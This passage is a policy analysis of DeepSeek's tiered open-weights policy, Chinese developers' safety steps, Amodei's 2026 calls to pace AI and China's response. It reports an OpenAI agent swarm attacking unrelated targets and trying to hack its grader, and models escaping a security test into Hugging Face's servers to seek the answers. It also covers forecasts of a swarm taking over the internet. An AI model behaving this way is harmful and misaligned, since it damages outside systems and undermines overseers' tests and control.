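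The policy lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. Even if DeepSeek's committee had decided that 58 was already too dangerous to release, a rival with no safety policy could quickly make that decision irrelevant by releasing a similar model. If several companies adopted tiers like these, each could wait for another to go first and then follow without a full review. Dangerous abilities would spread step by step, and later releases at each step would look harmless because a similar model was already out.

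A second release can also do harm. The second model may be cheaper to run, easier to modify, or better at the one part of an attack where the first is weak. DeepSeek's risk estimate includes a model's cumulative contribution, which is where this added risk should be counted. But an L1 model doesn't need the committee's approval, so the committee may never see the estimate.

The upper comparison also moves as the leading controlled models improve. If their cyber score rose from 75 to 90, a DeepSeek model scoring 80 would fall from L3 to L2, and DeepSeek would no longer have to document a safety margin before publishing it.

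If American companies slowed down or kept their best models in-house, the upper comparison would stay where it was and DeepSeek's models would reach L3 sooner. If DeepSeek kept to its policy, an American slowdown would therefore tighten the conditions on its open weights without any agreement between the two governments. The slowdown would not limit which models DeepSeek could train.

### The red lines

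The red lines are the part of the policy that should not change in response to competition. DeepSeek refers to red-line categories in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory published jointly.

The two organisations issued the first version in 2025, and the laboratory took the yellow and red lines in its July 2025 study from that version. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the report on that study, breaks a risk into the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. In a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, the environment might be an AI agent with access to the hospital's network, the threat source might be a criminal gang, and the capability might be writing code that exploits a flaw in the hospital's software. The threat source can also be the model itself. In February 2026, the laboratory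 updated its analysis in a second report with the same title (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

DeepSeek seems to think about risk in much the same way. According to 刘, it holds that systemic risk depends on a model's capabilities, its tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting in which it runs. DeepSeek can control the setting and ban dangerous users in its own service. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither, and it has only controlled which abilities it left in the model.

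L3 models need a safety margin, a gap between the remaining risk and the red line, because a model that stayed just below the line in DeepSeek's tests could cross it after release. DeepSeek's testers may have a few weeks with a model before it is released, while users will have years to find better prompts, connect it to new tools and retrain it.

Referring to an outside framework makes it harder for DeepSeek to quietly change its red lines when a model gets close to one. But it also makes DeepSeek rely heavily on Concordia AI, which helped write the framework, tested V4 Pro for a fee and has worked on a similar document with Zhipu. Few organisations in China do this work, so some overlap is hard to avoid, and Concordia AI has shown that it will publish unflattering findings about a client. Even so, if it overlooked a danger when helping to write the framework, it may well overlook the same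 danger when testing a model.

### What critics object to

ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. This is fair, but it is not a serious criticism by itself. The Future of Life Institute found that American frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds too, and a company can train a model to get around a threshold. The quality of the judgement matters more, and someone has to be able to check it.

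DeepSeek promises to publish more than before. It will release a model card with every general-purpose model. The card must state which risk areas DeepSeek evaluated, summarise the results (including any from outside testers), and explain why DeepSeek released the model. Chinese developers have rarely published safety results by the time a model launches, so this will be a large change if DeepSeek keeps its promise.

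However, the policy does not commit DeepSeek to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. An outsider could read that a margin existed without learning how large it was or how DeepSeek had measured it. 程, whose account is otherwise friendly, also asks how anyone would quantify such a margin. If DeepSeek held a model back, it might not publish a model card, and the public would then not hear about cases in which the policy had worked.

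The final decision also stays inside the company. DeepSeek keeps its evaluation teams separate from the teams that manage releases, which should protect the testers from some of the pressure to ship. But both work for the same management, which has seats on the committee. Product and operations staff, who have reasons to want a release, are also members.

The strongest reply to this objection is that DeepSeek has already commissioned an outside assessment, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), and had no say over its findings. But it came too late to affect the release. An outside assessment would be far more useful if DeepSeek had to wait for the findings before publishing an L2 or L3 model.

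The choice of risks also has gaps. Stelling and colleagues marked companies down for leaving out a risk without explaining why, and for having no open-ended search for dangers not listed in advance. DeepSeek's four areas do not include nuclear or radiological weapons, and because its evaluations are organised around those areas, a new kind of danger might not receive a rating.

刘 doubts that AI companies will enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with profit. That conflict may be weaker than it looks at DeepSeek, because the company earns its money from paid access and open weights let other firms take that business, as Zhipu found. Keeping an L3 model's weights private could therefore help DeepSeek's revenue as well as safety. A harder test would be keeping a finished model off its own paid service while a competitor sold something similar.

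For anyone who wants to slow AI, the policy's biggest gap is that its tiers cover only what DeepSeek may publish. The policy mentions the whole life cycle of a model, and DeepSeek promises to filter its training data and protect its weights from theft. But if DeepSeek built a powerful model and used it only to speed up its own research, the tiers would not apply, and Chinese law has the same gap.

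### DeepSeek's case for open weights

DeepSeek presents the policy as a way to keep publishing model weights. It says open weights speed up academic research, help the economy, and let outsiders inspect a model and check how it behaves. It adds that organisations can run the model on their own computers and keep their data under local control, and that defenders can adapt it to their needs instead of depending on a few closed systems that might fail.

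The argument that open weights allow outside inspection is the best supported. Groups such as FAR.AI and Neo Research can look for weaknesses in V4 Pro without DeepSeek's permission. The argument that open weights help defenders is weaker, because attackers can adapt the same model. Which side gains more depends on how fast defenders can find and fix flaws compared with how fast attackers can exploit them, and hospitals and small companies are often slow to install fixes.

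The policy is also in some tension with DeepSeek's usual licence. 程 reports that the licence and acceptable-use terms for open models will cover the harms listed in the policy. But DeepSeek has mostly released its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use a model for almost anything. DeepSeek would have to add separate terms to forbid particular uses, and criminals would ignore them.

The policy suits the mixed signals from Beijing, though that is not evidence that the government ordered it. In a July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping said that countries should encourage open source and called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against taking the remark about open source as a final decision in favour of open release, and thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the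 two aims. A company that publishes most of its weights and has written rules for withholding the rest is reasonably well prepared whether Beijing favours openness or control.

### How it compares with OpenAI's policy

The risks DeepSeek chose are similar to those American developers focus on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers' frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, on cyberattacks and on advanced autonomous behaviour. Several developers added harmful manipulation in 2025. The frameworks differ more in where they set their thresholds, how much safety margin they leave below them, and what the developer does when a model reaches one.

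OpenAI has chosen a different kind of threshold. Its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, measures a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools that were available in 2021. That baseline doesn't change when rivals publish new models, so the rival's release in the invented example would not have changed the new model's rating. The pressure that DeepSeek builds into its tiers still exists at OpenAI, which said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI also said that it would publicly announce any such change.

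DeepSeek and OpenAI differ most in their safety measures during development. According to 刘, OpenAI on 18 November 2026 described safety measures that run from training to deployment, and said it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. The remedies DeepSeek lists all apply to a model it is preparing to release. DeepSeek's rules are more relevant to open weights, because it publishes its main models while OpenAI sells access to most of its own.

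### MiniMax and the other Chinese developers

On the day DeepSeek published its policy, MiniMax launched its flagship model, M4, but withheld its weights. MiniMax says M4 is at the frontier of both Chinese and open models on most of the tasks it measured. The company also found in its own tests that M4 was strong at cryptography and at attacking software, and it strengthened the security of its own systems as a result, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*.

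MiniMax responded by reducing some of these abilities in the public version. It plans to give a separate version to a limited number of approved research institutions in China. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, a software directory entry that draws on the company's launch page, MiniMax plans to release the public version's weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. Customers could already use M4 through MiniMax's paid service. MiniMax decided on the hosted service and the weights separately, as DeepSeek's policy requires, but for one model and without published tiers.

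The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar that week, announcing on 5 December that they would limit access to their findings about weaknesses in cryptography and add safeguards to their models. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that such restrictions could ruin independent research on encryption. MiniMax's approach has the same drawback, since researchers outside the approved institutions will have only the weaker version.

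Other Chinese developers have taken smaller or less well documented steps.

| Developer | Steps by early December 2026 | Published tiers for withholding weights? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Company policy covering four risk areas | Yes |
| MiniMax | Reduced abilities and delayed weights for M4 | None found |
| Zhipu | Work with Concordia AI on a framework for open weights; staged release of GLM-5.3 | No company policy found |
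| Moonshot | Limits on offensive cyber use of Kimi | None found |
| Tencent | Two outside firms tested Hy4 before its release | None found |
| Alibaba | New restrictions on misuse, according to state media | None found |

Zhipu comes closest to DeepSeek. Three of its employees worked with five people from Concordia AI on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which was published in November and addresses the same problem. The joint framework does not by itself commit Zhipu's management to withholding a model. The company has also been inconsistent in how it releases models. Concordia AI reported in September that Zhipu was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, but Zhipu had published the weights of the smaller Flash version on the day it launched.

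The evidence about Alibaba is the thinnest. Ma writes in Global Times, a state newspaper, that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have "reportedly" disclosed new restrictions to curb misuse, but does not describe them. Ma presents the restrictions as part of a move toward greater responsibility by Chinese companies, and quotes an academic who describes the trend as stricter thresholds for frontier models, not a retreat from open source. That description fits DeepSeek and MiniMax reasonably well, but only a published document would show whether Alibaba has any threshold.

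M4 may soon show how DeepSeek's tiers work in practice. If MiniMax publishes the weights and M4 is stronger than any other open model in one of the four risk areas, DeepSeek will compare its own models against M4 in that area. A DeepSeek model that would have needed the committee's approval in November could then be L1 in January. In cyber, the effect would be smaller unless users find a way to restore the abilities that MiniMax removed from the public version.

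## The September 2026 call to slow AI and the Chinese response

DeepSeek's policy and MiniMax's delay limit which models the companies release. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of their American competitor Anthropic, published an essay calling for a broader limit on how fast companies develop AI. He described China as both a necessary partner and a danger. Within two days, two Chinese ministries and a state newspaper had attacked the essay.

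### The case for pacing

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, one of which is recursive self-improvement. Amodei writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps build the next generation of models, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI.

The other is an incident at OpenAI involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about the same behaviour in a more capable model, and thinks that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with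 a network of hijacked computers. This is one person's forecast, extrapolated from the recent speed of progress.

Amodei thinks the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything, so safety researchers would have learned little from studying them longer. Today's models do both, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

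The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | Who would act | What they would do | Progress by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company | Give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic had begun working with evaluators |
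| Democratic coordination | Companies and governments in democracies | Agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress | Amodei had outlined principles for legislation |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments together with authoritarian ones | Coordinate as far as possible, with ways to verify compliance | Washington had taken steps towards an incident hotline with Beijing |

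Amodei borrows the first step from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. It comes first because a promise to slow down is worth little unless outsiders can see whether the company has slowed. The second step needs government support because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

Under the plan, companies would continue training but take longer over each advance, and evaluators would confirm that they had used the extra time for safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier companies also signed a letter calling for the ability to pace frontier AI development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The day after the essay appeared, President Trump played down calls to slow AI and said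 that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### What the essays ask of China

Amodei argues that democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much time as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, those projects could pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as saying that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", because the Chinese projects would take risks with alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) that American companies are carefully preventing. He adds that even if the projects avoided those risks, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

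If the American lead is the time available for safety work, anything that lengthens it also allows a longer slowdown, which makes chip controls part of the plan. Amodei therefore urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, the essay also calls for a crackdown on chip smuggling and on remote use of data centres outside China, and for stronger measures against distillation.

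Amodei wants China to eventually agree to similar restrictions on the pace of AI development, with some way to verify its compliance. He acknowledges in the essay that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". In a CBS News interview the next day, he said the proposal's "toughest dilemma" was that China and other adversaries might choose not to slow down.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out on 30 November and is mostly about American legislation and Anthropic's own conduct. None of its three main headings is about China. Amodei restates the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which seems to rule out easing the controls in exchange for Chinese restraint. In a footnote, he welcomes the White House's work on the hotline. He also calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and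 undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises the rest of the argument about China as being that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. According to Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Amodei also intends his proposed principles for laws outside the United States. Under them, a government agency could block the training of a model that was too capable for its safeguards. Beijing could write such a rule for Chinese developers without negotiating with anyone, and the rule would fill the gap in Chinese law on models that are never released to the public.

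Part 2 also gives some idea of how long American companies could delay before losing their lead over China. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. A single six-week delay by every American company would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

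Amodei also wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Two 90-day waits would total about six months, the whole lead on the lower estimate. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. Even so, the democracies could not repeat such delays for long without a bigger lead or Chinese agreement.

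### Chip controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, but in 2026 the restrictions were looser than Amodei wanted. By February, Trump had approved limited sales of Nvidia's chips to China. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, were planning a bill to ban sales of certain chips. Warren announced the bill after meeting Amodei.

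Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described China as both approving and limiting imports of the chips it is allowed to buy, probably because the government also wants customers for Chinese chipmakers.

Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips remained restricted, but some seem to have reached China anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* cites reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was trained on Blackwell chips, at least partly in China. The foundation wants tighter controls and uses the case as evidence that the current ones let restricted chips through. If the reports are right, they also suggest that Chinese chips were not yet good enough for the best Chinese model.

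Supporters of the controls think China is held back mainly by a lack of computing power. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that computing power was likely to decide the competition, and that China's best chips were falling further behind America's. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

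Four bills in Congress would close particular gaps. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists them together as ways to preserve the American advantage.

| Bill | Gap it addresses | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Allied countries can still sell China chipmaking equipment and parts | Diplomacy with allies first, then penalties |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | The president can approve chip sales alone | Congress reviews chip exports much as it does arms sales |
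| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Exported chips must carry a way to verify their location |
| Remote Access Security Act | Chinese companies can rent restricted chips abroad | Export controls extend to remote use |

The MATCH Act would probably have the longest-lasting effect, since a country that can make its own advanced chips doesn't need to smuggle them. It would also control all items for the Chinese factories of concern that make advanced chips, according to *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?* (2026), a Daily Signal opinion piece in favour of the bill. In Part 2 Amodei was still asking for the first three bills. At the end of November, Chinese developers could buy some American chips legally and were apparently getting some restricted ones illegally, but they might lose access to both.

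### The distillation advisory

A few days before the first essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models such as Claude and GPT, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

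Distillation needs only a model's answers to a large number of questions, not its weights. Companies routinely and legitimately distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". Many companies do use distillation, but that does not answer the agencies' objection, which was to unauthorised copying. Some copying may be accidental, as when DeepSeek collected web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models. A campaign of questions aimed at Claude would be deliberate, and Anthropic could look for evidence of one in its own records, which the ministry could not search.

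The accusation also matters for efforts to slow AI, because the more Chinese progress depends on copying, the more an American slowdown would slow China too. If Chinese progress depends very little on copying, a crackdown on distillation would annoy Beijing and gain hardly any time.

When the essay appeared, Chinese officials were already responding to an American complaint about Chinese AI companies. Amodei repeated the complaint in the essay, which also called for cooperation.

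### Who replied, and for whom they speak

The Foreign Ministry gave the most restrained official answer. Asked about the essay on 14 September, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development together. In the quoted remarks, Guo dismissed Amodei's view of China but did not address whether AI should slow down.

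The Commerce Ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The ministry handles trade disputes, including the one over chips, so it had reason to concentrate on the export controls. As Stan points out, it treated one chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. Yet Amodei was arguing against the American government's position, since Trump had just rejected the call to slow down and had allowed chip sales that Amodei wanted to stop.

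Other parts of the Chinese state were also worried about AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. "Security" probably translates *anquan*, so the remark may have been more about espionage than about models escaping control.

Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, wrote the most. Its editorial of 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The Decoder, a Western technology site, had already used the phrase in the headline *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, about an essay that Amodei published in June.

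The editorial also argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. It therefore accepted that the risk exists, and anyone hoping for an agreement could make the same argument.

Over the following days, the paper quoted at least ten Chinese analysts in three reports: the one Stan describes, Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), and Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026).

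| Analyst | Position | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang Ligang | Telecoms and technology commentator | Amodei wants China's cooperation while restricting its chips, computing power and models |
| Xiao Qian | Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models |
| Liu Shaoshan | Director of embodied AI at the Shenzhen Institute | A company whose technology is said to decide national security becomes "strategic infrastructure" |
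| Ma Jihua | Telecoms industry expert | Every company wants the others to slow down while it keeps running |
| Li Yong | China Association of International Trade | The call is a face-saving excuse for companies whose spending has not given them an overwhelming lead |
| Zhou Mi | Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation | Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others |
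| Zhang Xiaorong | Cutting-Edge Technology Research Institute, Beijing | The leaders want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers |
| Liu Dian | Fudan University's China Institute | Audits and tests would slow competitors more than the leaders |
| Wang Peng | Beijing Academy of Social Sciences | The dispute is about who writes the industry's rules |
| Liang Huaixin | University of International Business and Economics | The demands protect American technological hegemony |

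A state newspaper chose the ten analysts to support its own editorial line, so their agreement is weak evidence of a consensus. Several work for state bodies, including Zhou, whose academy belongs to the Commerce Ministry. Most study trade, telecoms or politics. Xiao, who made one of the narrower points, is the closest to the Chinese safety community, because Tsinghua is the centre of CnAISDA. The ten do not include Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi, who had both signed warnings about catastrophic AI.

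Some of the reasoning is also impossible to disprove. Experts in Qi's report argue that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who oppose a moratorium are both trying to contain China. Both camps do want to keep the American lead, but if slowing down and speeding up both count as containment, so would any American policy on the pace of AI.

None of the ten speaks for a company that builds frontier models. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at one such company, DeepSeek, responded in a personal capacity with a blog post on 13 September that spread widely. Irene Zhang (2026) translated parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* for ChinaTalk, an American newsletter about Chinese technology and politics.

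Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, and expects AI to do this as well as Liu within a year. Liu thinks slowing down alone would be pointless, because other companies' models would still improve and end Liu's career. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," Liu writes. Amodei makes a similar argument about American companies and China. Liu's post is some evidence that people in Chinese labs feel the same pressure and might welcome a slowdown that applied to everyone.

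The post is much more hostile about who should control AI. Liu trusts neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to share the most advanced systems, and compares Anthropic controlling them to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu joined DeepSeek and stayed there because it publishes its models. Someone with this view might consider limits on open weights worse than the dangers they are supposed to prevent.

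DeepSeek did not comment in support of the post or ask Liu to remove it. Reactions on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly favourable, and some commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Zhang argues that Chinese technologists, who know their American counterparts better than most people in China do, are starting to believe that anti-Chinese ideology is all that motivates the Americans. Anthropic had given them some grounds for this belief in September 2025, when, as Chhabra told the Senate, it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities.

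Zhang thinks the misunderstanding goes deeper than this dispute. Political analysts in Beijing use balance sheets and polls to explain what American executives do, and often miss how sincerely those executives hold their beliefs. An acquaintance of Zhang's who had worked around AI for years was baffled to hear that Amodei's support for chip controls came simply from a commitment to democracy and a belief in the power of AI.

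The replies from ministries, newspapers and one employee do not establish what Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek or the heads of Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent think. A Chinese executive would find it awkward to endorse an essay that two ministries had just condemned, so public criticism or silence would reveal little about what the companies would accept in private. DeepSeek's December policy is better evidence, though it does not commit the company to developing models more slowly.

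### Cooperating with a country while holding it back

Most of the Chinese replies rest on the objection that the United States wants China's help on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised this objection with the Associated Press, asking what such cooperation would look like.

Rivals can cooperate on a shared danger. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, while Western countries continued to restrict technology exports to the Soviet bloc. A model that escapes control would endanger both China and America, whatever they think of each other's chip policies. They could, for example, exchange warnings about incidents without either side giving up its position, and the two governments have begun to discuss doing so.

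A mutual slowdown is harder because China is behind in AI, whereas by 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in the weapons they agreed to limit. If China slowed down under the current chip controls, it would give up some of its progress without gaining the chips or a chance to catch up. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) predicts that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

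Amodei's plan makes this worse. Tighter controls lengthen the lead, which lets the democracies slow down further by themselves (the plan's second step), but they also give China less reason to join in later (the third step). The plan is therefore much better designed for managing without China than for bringing it in. Amodei might accept that tradeoff, because a year of safety work under American control is worth having even if Beijing never agrees to anything.

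The American answer is that a Chinese lead would itself be dangerous, so the controls have to stay even if they make cooperation harder. Part of this answer is weak. Amodei claims that American companies are carefully preventing alignment risks, but his essay was prompted by an OpenAI swarm that attacked outside targets, and he admits that similar but less severe incidents happened at Anthropic. Published tests of both countries' models support some concern about misuse of the Chinese ones, but not the contrast that Amodei draws.

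The military argument is more serious but incomplete. Bauschard, an American writer on AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that a country can lead in one area and trail in another, and that a better model does not produce drones by itself. Someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the crews. A lead in AI would matter if it gave a specific advantage, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks that the other side cannot detect or repair.

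How convincing this argument is depends on whether AI will soon improve itself very quickly. If progress stays gradual, a few months' lead in models will probably matter less than factories and energy, as Bauschard says, and the controls do more harm than good by reducing cooperation. If AI does improve itself very quickly, a lead of a few months could become enormous before the other side caught up. Amodei expects this rapid improvement, so the fear of a Chinese lead is at least consistent with the rest of the essay.

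A Chinese official who believed the same thing would have just as much reason to fear an American lead. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to building AI with general human-level abilities, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before they succeeded. A large American lead, though meant to make America safer, could therefore make China more dangerous for a time.

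The Chinese suspicion that a slowdown would preserve the existing order also has some American support. *America First*, which is openly speculative, suggests that coordination between American laboratories alone might slow open models elsewhere and maintain the American lead. Companies could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal work as much. People who want to reduce the risk may find such coordination encouraging, but in Beijing it would look like a way to keep China behind without consulting it.

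The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that China would accept the third step as Amodei describes it. But it does little to justify China refusing narrower cooperation, and it doesn't affect whether DeepSeek or Alibaba should test their models more carefully, since they could do that under any chip policy.

### Whether the call serves the market leaders

The other common Chinese charge, that the call protects companies that are already ahead, is popular in America too. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when it called for everyone to slow down.

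The essay's timing was convenient. Global Times notes that it appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans for a record share sale. Zhang Xiaorong suggests that Anthropic could present any future slowdown in revenue as responsible leadership. However, AI companies don't usually try to attract investors by warning that AI agents might take over the internet within a year.

Global Times also cites Anthropic's contracts for computing power as evidence that the company had no intention of slowing down. Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX and more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years, which together come to at least $25 billion a year. The contracts don't show that the call was insincere, because Anthropic can use the capacity to serve customers or do safety research as well as to train more capable models. But they would make a long slowdown in sales very expensive.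 They also give Musk, who endorsed the essay, a financial reason to keep Anthropic happy, since it is a large SpaceX customer.

Ma Jihua predicted in September that "no company will actually slow down." At that point Anthropic had not paused or slowed its work, as the Wall Street Journal noted. By the end of November it had delayed pretraining by six weeks, put off the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved, and begun moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. These are the companies' own accounts, but if they are accurate, Ma was wrong about both companies.

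The steps were modest, though. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, while Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day.

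The gap between 14 days and 90 fits either explanation. A company that sincerely wanted a slowdown would still hesitate to take on a burden that its competitors could ignore, and one that wanted to hold its rivals back would also ask for a law that bound them. The two explanations differ on whether Anthropic would give anything up while others are free to carry on, and it has done so for at least six weeks.

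Liu Dian's point about the cost of compliance is only partly right. The rules in Part 2 would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would be exempt until it came close enough to threaten the leaders. Moonshot is in roughly that position. An American law would not govern how it trains models in Beijing, but the global version of the plan would.

Anthropic's interests are clearest in the parts of the essay about China. Restrictions on chips and distillation would hurt companies that undercut Anthropic's prices and publish models that anyone can run without paying it. Anthropic would lose time and money if it slowed down first, but almost nothing from the measures against China, since it already turns away Chinese customers. Amodei's support for chip controls, which began long before his call for a slowdown, could also come from a sincere belief in democracy.

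## The November 2026 Qiushi article and what outsiders can see of Chinese debate

*Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the twice-monthly theory journal of the Communist Party's Central Committee, published an article on 16 November 2026 about an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves extremely fast. The article warned that AI could then develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. It appeared two months after Chinese ministries had attacked Amodei's call to slow AI.

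The Qiushi article is evidence of a change in policy only to the extent that a Party journal reflects what the leadership intends. People who hope for an agreement with China would like to read it as such a change.

### How far the article goes

Jacques Thibodeau, who writes about AI safety, discussed the article five days later in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Thibodeau attributes the warning to the journal and names no author. The author matters because Qiushi prints both speeches by Xi Jinping and essays by outside scholars, and a scholar's essay commits the leadership to very little.

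The article describes much the same danger that Amodei had given as a main reason for pacing, but it does not call for slowing AI down.

Thibodeau reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) in an outlet this authoritative. It fits a trend described in Sheehan (2024), in which safety was rising on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. Thibodeau notes that others may take the article as the journal's own view and see no shift in policy.

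Both readings could be right, because Sheehan is comparing the article's wording with what similar outlets have printed before, while the doubters are asking what the government will do. Strong words in an important journal sometimes come before a new policy, but they can also be an easy substitute for one.

Other articles from the same publisher give some support to the doubters. On the same day, Qiushi published an essay by the philosopher Zhou Guoping (2026), *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵* ("In the age of AI, our mental powers are more precious"). Zhou regards AI as a machine that people made, sees no clear sign that it will become conscious, and thinks people determine whether it does good or harm. In June, Yang Jianlei (2026) called AI a tool of production in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in the sister journal Red Flag Manuscripts. Yang worried that public panic about machines replacing people could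 lead to strategic misjudgement.

Zhou's doubts about consciousness don't answer the warning, because an AI system can pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a July commentary by Zhong Yan (2026) on Qiushi's website, explained why. It described how OpenAI's models had broken out of a security test and into Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for the test's answers. Zhong compared this to a candidate who leaves the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers. The models had no malice and were only doing whatever the task seemed to need.

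Zhong concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, but that refusing to develop AI must never be the response. The commentary blamed the United States for leaving safety to the market. The experts Zhong cited on whether AI might escape control, including Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, all made their careers in the West, although many Chinese scientists have also warned that it could.

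Qiushi's editors were therefore already familiar with the idea behind the November article. Zhong had reported Musk's view that AI might escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. The November warning, however, appeared in the journal itself, which has more standing than its website. This is good evidence that the leadership is willing to let the argument circulate among officials, but weak evidence that anyone in government plans to slow AI, particularly as the journal was also publishing people who think AI is simply a useful machine.

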